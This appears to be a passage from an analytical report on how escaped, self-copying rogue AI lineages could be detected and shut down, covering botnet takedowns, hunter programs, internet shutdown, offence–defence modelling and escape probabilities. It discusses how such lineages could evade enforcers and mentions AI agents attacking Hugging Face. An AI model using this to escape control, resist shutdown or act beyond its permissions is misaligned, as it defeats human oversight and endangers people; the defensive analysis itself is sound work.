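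OpenAI supplied these agents with enough hardware for hundreds of them to run a large model for days at a time. To mount a similar attack, a free-living lineage would have to find that much computing power for itself, and the machines' owners could notice.

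## How could rogue AI be shut down once found?

A company can turn off a rogue copy that runs on its own machines. An escaped copy runs on somebody else's machine, which enforcers can reach only if they have the owner's permission, get a court order or exploit a security flaw. Possible measures range from those that affect only the rogue AI's own accounts to cutting off the internet or destroying electronics across whole countries.

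### Closing accounts and seizing servers

A cloud provider that identifies a rogue AI among its customers can stop the copies within seconds, without hacking, because it controls the machines they run on. If the identification is right, nobody else is harmed. Freelancing sites and exchanges can close the accounts that bring in money. Issuers of some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can also freeze coins, but nobody can freeze bitcoin that a copy keeps in its own wallet.

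The hard part is closing all the accounts at about the same time. Suppose a lineage has 100 copies, five at each of 20 providers, and each provider has a 95% chance of removing all five on the agreed day. If the providers' chances are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% each, it is about 82%. If one provider fails, its five copies can grow back to 100 in a little over four weeks by doubling every week, and they may work out how the others were detected.

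Acting quickly can also destroy evidence. A provider that immediately wipes a disk loses the passwords and messages that might have led to other copies, but if it waits and watches, the copies may spread. It can avoid most of this problem by pausing the rented machine and saving its memory and disk for investigators.

If a provider won't cooperate, police can seize its servers, but only where a court will allow it. Police have often done this to *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that take orders from criminals' servers. A rogue lineage may have no such servers, since each copy can decide for itself what to do. But it may have other weak points. In Guan and colleagues' worm, copies on small machines relied on a few machines with GPUs, so seizing those would have disabled many copies at once, at least until they found replacements.

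### Cleaning hijacked machines

Somebody has to delete a copy on a hijacked machine, because there is no account to close. They also have to fix the flaw that let it in, or another copy can get in the same way. This cleanup is expensive even when the machine's owner is willing to do it. After Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows computers in August 2003, 19 research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each on recovery over five weeks. Many owners never notice an infection, which is one reason the Conficker worm of 2008 survived for years after a patch was available.

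Police have sometimes cleaned privately owned computers without waiting for the owners to act. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install *ransomware* (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other malicious programs. They then used Emotet's update system to send infected computers a file that removed Emotet.

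PlugX is spyware that the US Justice Department attributes to hackers working for China. French police and the security company Sekoia gained control of an internet address that infected machines contacted for orders, and found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI obtained nine court warrants to send this command to computers in the United States.

| | Emotet | PlugX |
|---|---|---|
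| What police controlled | Hundreds of servers | One server address |
| How they removed the program | Sent a file through its update system | Sent its own self-delete command |
| Machines | About 1.6 million infections identified worldwide, over 45,000 of them in the US | 4,258 cleaned in the US |
| Period | January to April 2021 | August 2024 to January 2025 |

The Emotet operation was larger and faster, but criminals had rebuilt the botnet by November 2021. The US operation against PlugX shows the limits of a national court's authority. Sekoia had counted about 2.5 million internet addresses, from some 170 countries, contacting the PlugX server over six months. One computer can use several addresses, but the American warrants clearly covered only a small share of the infections, and every other country had to decide whether to delete the program.

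Both operations depended on malicious software that obeyed whoever controlled its server. A rogue AI probably wouldn't have a delete command. But copies that work together have to accept messages from one another, which enforcers could try to forge. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent dropped a plan because another had vetoed it, so an investigator posing as an agent on the message board might have been able to call off parts of the attack. A more careful lineage would use digital signatures to check who sent each message.

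### Programs that hunt other programs

Without the owner's help or a command channel, enforcers would have to break into an infected machine, much as the rogue copy did. A program could do this by itself, moving from machine to machine in search of rogue copies. People have tried this several times, with mixed results.

The first attempt to remove a self-copying program from a network was made more than 50 years ago. In 1971 Bob Thomas created Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper to find and remove it, according to OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*. By then a version of Creeper could also copy itself, according to *The "Worm" Programs Early Experience with a Distributed Computation* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982). Removing Creeper was easy because no more than 28 machines could run it,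 their operators had agreed to the experiment, and the program didn't hide or resist.

In experiments at Xerox, Shoch and Hupp built worms that borrowed idle computers for useful work. One night they left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that a corrupted copy was crashing every computer it entered and then searching for another. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, but the worm had an emergency stop, and a special message sent over the network shut down every copy. By then, 100 computers had crashed. Shoch and Hupp later built a "worm watcher", a separate program that could restrict or shut down a worm that grew too large.

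Welchia was a much larger test, run without anyone's consent. It appeared about a week after Blaster, got in through the same Windows flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for machines to infect produced so much traffic that it blocked networks. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), it brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a standstill.

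Blaster had done the Navy no such harm because the Navy's antivirus software recognised it, but the software didn't yet recognise Welchia. The Navy also had the patch and was about to install it, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems. A hunting program that patches other people's machines skips such tests. In this case testing was the wrong choice, and a Navy official regretted not installing the patch two days sooner.

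Other government departments had trouble too. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had handled Blaster well but was "hit pretty hard" by Welchia. In September, a virus infected the US system for checking visa applicants. The system went down for nine hours, and no American consulate could issue visas. Officials did not name the virus, but ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) cites a message to embassies saying that Welchia had been found in one facility.

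On 21 August 2003, days after Welchia appeared, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Antivirus companies might also block such worms. When Japan was considering a "good" virus, an adviser at the security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that F-Secure would let its products block one, because "a worm is a worm is a worm". So a hunter would have to get past the defences of the people it was trying to help, unless security companies agreed in advance to let it through.

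### How many hunters would it take?

Welchia's traffic was a design fault, and a better program might avoid it. Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, tried to work out how a hunting program could remove a worm without flooding the network. Their predators multiply only after finding an infected machine, so they stop spreading when the worm is gone. The model borrows the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey:

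dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy

Here x is the number of infected machines and y is the number of predators. Each infected machine infects r new machines per hour, a measures how easily predators find and remove infections, and b sets how fast predators multiply when they do.

The number of infected machines falls whenever the number of predators, y, is greater than r/a. If the defenders can release that many at the start, the predators don't need to copy themselves. If they can't, the defenders have to choose the predators' copying rate, b, carefully. The worm spreads widely before the predators catch up if b is too low, and the predators overrun the network if it is too high.

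Toyoizumi and Kara applied the model to Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines within 14 hours in July 2001. Its r was about 2, and they assumed that a was 1/100, so 200 predators would have been enough to make the number of infected machines fall. Even a single predator, released when 100 machines were infected and allowed to multiply at the right rate, could have kept the total of infected machines and predators to about 2,000.

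This depends heavily on the assumed value of a. Code Red found machines to infect by trying random addresses. At two infections an hour among 359,000 vulnerable machines, one copy reached any particular machine at a rate of about 1/180,000 per hour. If a predator searched the same way, r/a would be 359,000, or one predator for every vulnerable machine. Toyoizumi and Kara wanted predators to follow the traffic that a spreading worm produces, but to reach the assumed value of a, this would have to work about 1,800 times better than random search. A rogue AI lineage that spread quietly would produce much less traffic to follow.

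A rogue AI would probably spread far more slowly than Code Red. For a lineage that doubles every two days, the growth rate r is only about 0.014 per hour, so the enforcers would need about 1/140 as many hunters as they would against Code Red, at the same value of a.

The case for self-copying predators has also weakened since then. An early argument for them, repeated in *Using Predators to Combat Worms and Viruses* (2004), was that central servers couldn't distribute patches fast enough during an outbreak. Automatic updates now reach most well-maintained computers without a worm to carry them. Most of the machines that remain unpatched no longer get updates or have owners who turned updates off, and a predator would have to enter those machines without permission.

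### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, considers AI versions of these programs in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe, and he asks what the United States could do about it alone and at short notice. He excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. His conclusions therefore apply to cases where milder measures have already failed to contain the lineage.

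*Digital vermin* are programs that would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would work like cryptojacking software, except that the calculations would be useless. According to Vermeer, they would need the hacking skill to enter new systems and stay there, the ability to change themselves so they can compete with the rogue AI, and ideally a kill switch.

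He treats the kill switch as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. The Xerox worm is a good argument for including one anyway. Without a kill switch, people would have to remove the vermin, which are designed to resist removal, one machine at a time.

A more basic problem is that vermin take computing power from everyone. They would deliberately cause disruption similar to what Welchia caused by accident when it blocked the Navy's network. A hospital whose servers were full of useless calculations would still be harmed, even if the calculations also hindered a rogue AI. Vermin make the most sense on machines that nobody needs, but a rogue AI that could move elsewhere would leave those machines first.

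*Hunter/killer AI* would instead look for the rogue AI and remove it from each machine. Vermeer gives it three requirements.

The first is advanced hacking ability. Vermeer thinks this would be available, since a rogue AI able to spread around the world would show that such ability already existed. Palisade's tests partly support him, since the most successful model broke into its target in most runs. But a rogue AI can choose any weak machine, while a hunter has to get into the one the rogue is on. If the rogue fixes the flaw it used, even an equally skilled hunter needs another way in. The hunter doesn't need to break in if the machine's owner cooperates.

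Second, the hunter must be able to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power. There is almost no evidence on whether it could, because nobody tried to remove Guan and colleagues' worm. The hunter would also have to recognise its target. Many honest customers may run the open model that the rogue started from, so deleting every file that exactly matched the rogue's known weights could delete their copies too. It would also miss any rogue copy that had retrained itself, and defining the target more broadly would delete more innocent models.

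The third is that the hunter stays under human control or is reliably aligned with people, because losing control of it would create a second rogue AI.

### Can a controlled hunter win?

Vermeer worries that the second and third requirements may be incompatible. A hunter that had to respect limits and wait for approval might lose to a rogue AI that did neither, and one independent enough to win might no longer be under control. He describes both kinds of program as tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no freedom to act on their own, but a hunter that adapts to a clever opponent would need quite a lot of freedom.

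He replies that a hunter could have whole data centres of computing power reserved for it, while a rogue AI would have to gather what it could from scattered devices and overcome their defences. This might make up for the limits on the hunter, if capability depends in practice on computing power. The incumbents' advantage in computing power is certainly large enough to make this worth trying. The hunter could run in a data centre and send commands from there, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, so it wouldn't need to fit on the infected machine.

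In Toyoizumi and Kara's model, the removal rate depends on a times y, so if a rule makes each hunter half as effective, defenders with extra computing power can cancel the loss by doubling the number of hunters. With enough computing power, they could also release more than r/a hunters at the start, so none would need the ability to copy itself, which would remove one of the main dangers of counter-worms.

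Adding more hunters doesn't speed up human approval, however. During a delay of D hours, an unchecked population grows by a factor of e^(rD), where r is its growth rate per hour. Two hours of waiting would multiply infections by about 55 for a worm as fast as Code Red, but would add only 3% to a lineage that doubles every two days. Requiring human approval is therefore practical against a slow lineage but not against a very fast one. People could shorten the wait by approving certain actions in advance, such as pausing a suspect machine for an hour, while still making decisions about permanent deletion themselves.

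The extra computing power helps least with machines the hunter can't reach, such as those that are switched off or offline. It also can't make an unwilling government let the hunter in. Vermeer's reply therefore seems strongest for a lineage that is fairly slow, online and hosted mostly by cooperative companies, which is also when the milder measures work best. He considers tool AI more likely to be effective than his other two options, but calls it highly speculative.

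### Shutting down the internet

If rogue copies need the internet to spread and coordinate, people could try to turn it off. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this.

One option is to attack the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for data. If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to gain control of nearly all these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

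A second target is the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes the servers easier for the US government to control. However, other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day if the root servers were shut down. An AI could also save the numerical addresses it needs and stop using names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

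The third way is to disconnect the hardware. There are over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites, domestic connections and private cables would remain. Cutting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every country.

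None of the three would remove any copies. At best, they would slow the rogue AI's spread while people looked for it, and those people would have to organise the search without the internet. Banks, emergency services and power companies would lose their connections too. A shutdown would also cut off hunters that ran in a distant data centre. Vermeer suggests using the hunters first and then restricting the internet to stop the surviving copies from spreading. This avoids part of the conflict, but the hunters would be of little use afterwards unless they could work locally.

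### Destroying the electronics

Vermeer's last resort is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, the burst of energy produced when a nuclear weapon explodes in space. The pulse can induce high voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest, it could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components.

The practical difficulties are severe. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and windowless metal walls reduce it to about a tenth, so the data centres that matter most might survive. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

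An electromagnetic pulse would probably also damage electricity grids, and people might need power and computers more than the rogue AI did, especially if it had backups or shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions that create the pulse for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer would rather cut the power to the data centres the AI is using, where defenders know which ones they are. He doubts that all the conditions for using a pulse could be met, even against an AI that threatened human survival.

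He concludes overall that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once a rogue AI has spread worldwide, partly because he considers only what one country could do alone and immediately. He accepts that plans agreed with other countries in advance would make more measures possible, including fast local action that does much less harm to everyone else.

### Whose AI is it, and whose machines?

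Such plans don't seem to exist yet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises, called Robot Insurgency, that RAND began in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played senior members of the US National Security Council. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that it was unclear who was behind it. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread across the world.

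In the first part, the participants' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to be ready for a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so blaming the wrong culprit could have delayed the shutdown or started a war.

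Identifying the attacker takes time in real incidents too. After Hugging Face cut off its attackers, OpenAI took a week to find evidence that they were its own agents. If a lineage doubles every two days, a week's delay lets it grow about 11-fold. The exercises didn't measure how long a decision would take, and RAND's designers chose both the one-week gap and the uncertainty about the attacker.

Participants in all four exercises also wanted to shut down particular machines, but found that the government was poorly equipped to do so. It didn't know which systems were most at risk, and private companies owned and ran most of what it wanted to turn off. Many robots might have come from abroad, so it would also need foreign manufacturers' help. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into such machines. In two exercises, people raised security and civil rights concerns,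 since anyone who gained control of the switches could turn off a great many products.

The participants wanted to set up, before any crisis, a back channel with China for discussing rogue AI. In one exercise, they pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary phones and email, so officials would also need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An owner who isolates a data centre doesn't need to know whether the program inside belongs to China, a criminal gang or nobody, and can reconnect it if the alarm was false.

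## Does attack or defence have the advantage?

A lead in resources protects the incumbents only if stopping an attack doesn't take too many times more resources than launching one. Suppose they have 1,000 times as much money and computing power as a rogue lineage. If defence takes 10 times the resources of attack, they can stop everything the lineage does with 1% of what they own. If it takes 10,000 times the resources, they could stop only a tenth of what the lineage can do, even using everything they own.

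Security researchers call this comparison the *offence–defence balance*. If k is the cost of defence divided by the cost of the attack it stops, and ρ is again the ratio of rogue to incumbent resources, the incumbents must commit a fraction

f = k × ρ

of their resources. The earlier table of growth rates assumed that k was 1. A lineage with 10,000 H100s would have about 1/6,000 of today's AI computing power, so stopping it would take about 0.2% of the incumbents' resources at k = 10, but 17% at k = 1,000.

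k has no single value. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the balance between attack and defence is meaningful only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific adversaries. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He concluded that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

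### How the balance changes with scale

The balance can also shift even when both sides increase their spending at the same rate. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give the example of a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful.

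They apply the same reasoning to software. An attacker wants a *zero-day*, a flaw that the people who could fix it don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that make equal efforts, the formula gives these results:

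| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly helps the attacker. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Better AI tools make searching easier for everyone, so they could favour attackers for a while and defenders later.

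A resource lead lets defenders get through the dangerous middle stage sooner. If they find 95 of the 100 flaws and a poorer attacker finds five, the attacker will have, on average, only 0.25 zero-days, meaning flaws the defenders missed. But there is a 23% chance that the attacker has at least one, and one may be enough to get in.

The model assumes nobody adds new flaws during the search, so its result applies only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers create them. It also assumes the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. A more serious problem for defence against rogue AI is that the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, when an attacker could still use all 100 flaws on a television box that never gets updates.

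More spending doesn't always favour the defender in the end, and Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as an example. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and interceptors stop 90% of them, 1 missile gets through out of 10, and 100 get through out of 1,000. The ship probably can't fire a huge number of interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. Tricking people and releasing pathogens also matter here, but Garfinkel and Dafoe leave those kinds of attack to future work.

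### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this programme, Project Glasswing, an example of "differential access" and says it was limited to a few major technology companies. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

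Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to the new model. The participants also had much more money to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Either explanation is still encouraging about the value of a resource lead. If spending caused the rise, defenders can buy security, and the incumbents have plenty of money.

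The software library curl may show what the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table looks like. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Most software is probably far from this point. The Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 flaws in October alone, according to the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

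An attacker must find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI is more confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance at the second step, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. AI that is better at exploiting flaws helps defenders a little, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real, but it also gives them less time to install a patch after a flaw becomes public. Epoch AI's conclusion rests on about fifteen sets of tests, only one of which was specifically about defence, so researchers know much more about how fast AI is improving at attack than at defence.

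### The autumn rise in attacks

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with software that security teams built to test their own networks. These tools work faster than human hackers, search more thoroughly and learn immediately from their failures.

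None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. This may explain why officials said at the start of November that they hadn't seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws. So far the main change is that attacks cost less. Organisations that already follow good practice may still be able to defend themselves cheaply, but those that relied on nobody bothering to attack them can't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) had warned that AI could remove the main limit on the number of attacks, the shortage of skilled people to carry them out.

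As far as anyone has reported, people are behind these attacks, but a rogue lineage could use the same tools on the same neglected machines. It could also do more if its model were strong enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in the spring, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that by 1 December, two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours.

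### Patching in a hurry

Patching within hours leaves little time for testing. If one patch in 1,000 broke something important, a project that issued 1,000 a month would cause about one breakdown a month. In 2003 this worry led the US Navy to delay the patch that would have kept out Welchia. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) add in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many organisations depend on the same software, a bad update hits all of them at once, so they can't count on each other's systems to keep working.

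Slow patching is risky too, because attackers can learn about a flaw from the published patch, much as Guan and colleagues' worm used public warnings to get information about flaws. A company can compromise by updating a small share of its machines first and the rest a few hours later if nothing breaks. But the remaining machines are exposed while it waits, and each hour of waiting is riskier when the attacker is faster.

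### Adding layers

Defenders can also make an attacker get past several obstacles, such as a password, a firewall and a program that looks for unusual behaviour. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how well this works against huge numbers of AI attackers. If each of n layers fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through is

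L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

If a defence has ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of five attacks succeeds. Five million attacks would do no better against 27 layers. The attacker therefore needs a million times as many attempts to offset less than three times as many layers. If the resources needed for each layer don't rise too steeply, k falls in this case as the conflict grows.

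The result assumes that attackers don't learn from their attempts, but the NCSC says the new tools do. An attacker that remembers how it broke each layer has to break it only once. If a layer takes 20 tries on average, 15 layers take about 300 tries, which is not many for a program. Defenders then have to notice the attacker before it finishes.

In an example Lohn gives, defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, and when they do, they throw the attacker out and repair whatever it broke. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through all 15 layers of defence is under 5%. But if the attackers were stealthier and defenders noticed only 1% of attempts, nearly 6,000 would get through by the same formula. The NCSC describes today's AI attacks as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may not be.

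Lohn's calculation is about one well-protected target, but a lineage looking for somewhere to run can pick a machine with only one layer of defence. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* argues that attackers have had the advantage across the whole internet for decades, and that policymakers should favour defences that protect many users at once. For example, an internet provider that blocks a known attack protects all its customers, including those who have never installed an update.

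### Waiting for permission

Defending agents usually have less freedom to act than attacking ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and sorted systems into four levels by how much they may do without human approval, from only making recommendations to planning and acting from start to finish with little or no human involvement. It found that attacking agents were more autonomous, while defending agents often had to wait for a person to approve their actions.

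The difference makes sense because mistakes do more harm to defenders. A defender that crashes its own company's server causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker that crashes a stranger's server has only wasted an attempt. The survey may exaggerate the gap, since many of the attacking agents worked on practice targets, where mistakes harm nobody. But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, sees a similar imbalance in practice. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

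Human approval takes time and also raises k. In the earlier example, one sweep of 10 million agents produced 10,000 false alarms. If a person spent ten minutes on each, checking them all would take more than 200 people a full working day. Cheaper AI doesn't reduce that work unless AI does some of the checking.

The four levels describe how much authority people give a system, and the same model can work at any of them. People could therefore narrow the gap without a better model, for example by approving easily reversible actions in advance, as with hunter/killer AI.

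### When one success is enough

Enforcers can lose many fights over servers and still shrink the rogue population. Most owners can wipe an infected machine and restore their files from a backup. Some attacks, such as the theft of secrets, do lasting harm, but the victims usually survive and can improve their defences.

Defence is much harder against an engineered pathogen, Bengio's chief example, than against a software attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning about software suggests why. Defenders can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, and a patched machine is safe from that attack. A vaccine does the same job for people, but scientists have to identify the pathogen, design the vaccine and test it. Factories then have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them.

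Suppose a vaccine took only 100 days to arrive and infections doubled every five days. After 20 doublings, 100 cases would become about 100 million if nothing else slowed the spread. Having 1,000 times the attacker's resources would help the defender only as far as it shortened the delay. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but it can't speed up trials and manufacturing nearly as much.

Defenders do much better if they spend the money before an attack. Cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks slow the spread of many airborne diseases, including new ones. DNA suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences, which is much cheaper than fighting an epidemic. A rogue AI would need a laboratory and people or robots to work in it, so it might leave traces before it could release a pathogen.

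Even so, incumbents who win every contest over servers and money could still lose to one pathogen, so their position is only as strong as their weakest defence against this kind of attack. They must also stop more attempts the longer the defence has to last.

### Rogues that want to destroy or threaten

A rogue lineage trying to grow has to keep finding machines and money, and the incumbents can use their larger resources against it at every step. One trying only to destroy needs just enough resources for a single attack. The strategy-stealing assumption gives little reassurance about this second kind of lineage, because the assumption concerns how much influence each party ends up with, and a lineage doesn't need a share of influence to cause destruction.

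A lineage can also make threats with few resources. Suppose a lineage with $1 million threatens to cause $10 billion of damage, and the victim thinks there is a 1% chance that it can and will. The victim's expected loss is $100 million, so it might be tempted to pay $50 million, which would make the lineage 50 times richer. The incumbents' wealth gives them more to lose and doesn't make the threat less frightening.

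A threat also has drawbacks for the lineage. It reveals the lineage's existence to the incumbents, who have far greater resources to search for it. They may also doubt that it would carry out the threat, since destroying the power grid would probably shut down its own servers. But that risk wouldn't deter a rogue AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, modelled how different attackers choose their targets. The attacker can attack a single firm or an AI model that many firms' agents depend on. The shared model is harder to break into, and attacking it attracts more attention from the authorities. With their example numbers, an attacker who mainly wants money chooses the shared model only if at least 36 agents depend on it, while one who mainly wants to do harm chooses it if at least five do.

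Nagaraj and Lee argue that most past attackers were criminals, who had good reasons to avoid causing a systemic disaster. Past attacks therefore give little information about an attacker who wants such a disaster and may cause no incidents before it. This is a reason not to take too much comfort from the attacks of 2026.

### Can defensive AI prevent irreversible losses?

The rest of Nagaraj and Lee's model deals with harm that nobody can undo, such as a huge payment that is already final. In their model, such harm takes no time at all. If it comes at an average rate Λ (lambda), the chance that it happens within a time T is

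1 − e^(−ΛT)

Monitoring doesn't appear in this formula because a monitor detects the harm only after it has happened. The only way to lower the chance of harm is to lower Λ by making the action impossible. Trading firms, for example, set a hard limit on order size because they can't take back an order that has gone through.

Monitoring can even make irreversible harm more likely if the attacker adapts. In the model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that monitors can detect, whose harm is reversible, and attacks that are both undetectable and irreversible. When defenders spend more on detection, the attacker moves its effort to the second kind. Nagaraj and Lee's formulas and example numbers give these results:

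| | No spending on detection | High spending on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effort in undetectable attacks | 14% | 99.8% |
| Reversible harm | 0.93 | less than 0.01 |
| Irreversible harm | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Total harm | 1.08 | 0.40 |

Nagaraj and Lee stress that irreversible harm rises to about 2.7 times its starting level. But total harm falls by almost two-thirds, so detection makes things worse overall only if irreversible harm is more than about 3.7 times as bad, per unit, as reversible harm. Human extinction would exceed that threshold, though a lost payment may not.

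How well this applies to rogue AI depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that irreversible harm comes without warning. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can help if the harmful action takes longer than defenders need to notice and react. A payment may go through in a fraction of a second, but making a pathogen probably takes weeks or months, which gives enforcers time to find the lineage before it releases the pathogen.

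The other assumption is that the attacker's total effort is fixed. Enforcers reduce that effort when they shut down rogue copies, whichever kind of attack the copies were planning. In the example, enforcers would have to remove about 86% of the attacker's capacity to bring irreversible harm back to its starting level. This is a demanding target, but a defence that aims to shrink the rogue population is attempting even more.

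In the model, defenders facing a capable enough attacker should also spend nothing on detection and everything on prevention. The attacker capability at which this happens depends heavily on the defender's budget. It is about 2.5 when the budget is 1, but the same formula gives about 134 when the budget is 3. Incumbents with a very large lead can probably do both. None of these numbers comes from real data, and Nagaraj and Lee present them only as illustrations.

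The model shows that defensive AI is useless against irreversible losses if it only watches and reacts, and there is no time to react. This doesn't rule out other uses of defensive AI, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend using it to find dangerous options and remove them in advance. That is difficult because somebody, or some AI, has to think of a dangerous option before the attacker does.

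## What if the enforcers must succeed for ever?

A common argument against relying on aligned AI to contain rogue AI is that the enforcers have to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Some simple arithmetic supports this argument.

Suppose each rogue lineage has a chance p of getting past the enforcers, and one lineage's luck doesn't affect another's. The enforcers stop a given lineage with probability 1 − p, so they stop all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one gets past them is therefore

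1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1% and 1,000 lineages appear each year, this chance is about 63% in the first year and over 99% within five years. To reduce it to 1% a year, the enforcers could let through only one lineage in 100,000. If the number of lineages tripled every year, as the stock of AI chips did in 2025, p would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the risk constant.

If all the enforcers shared a flaw, the assumption of independence would fail. Lineages that could exploit it would escape together, so there might be years with no escapes followed by one with hundreds.

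The arithmetic is correct, but it counts escapes, and an escape may not be a catastrophe. The escaped lineage may die out by itself, or enforcers may catch it a month later. Either way, people still have a chance to recover unless the lineage has already done something irreversible, such as releasing a pathogen.

### How a lineage dies out

Mathematicians use a *branching process* to model a population like this. Each copy makes a random number of new copies, R on average, before someone removes it. If R is below 1, the lineage always dies out in the end. The first copy makes R new ones on average, these make R² between them, and so on, so the expected number of copies that ever exist is

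1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

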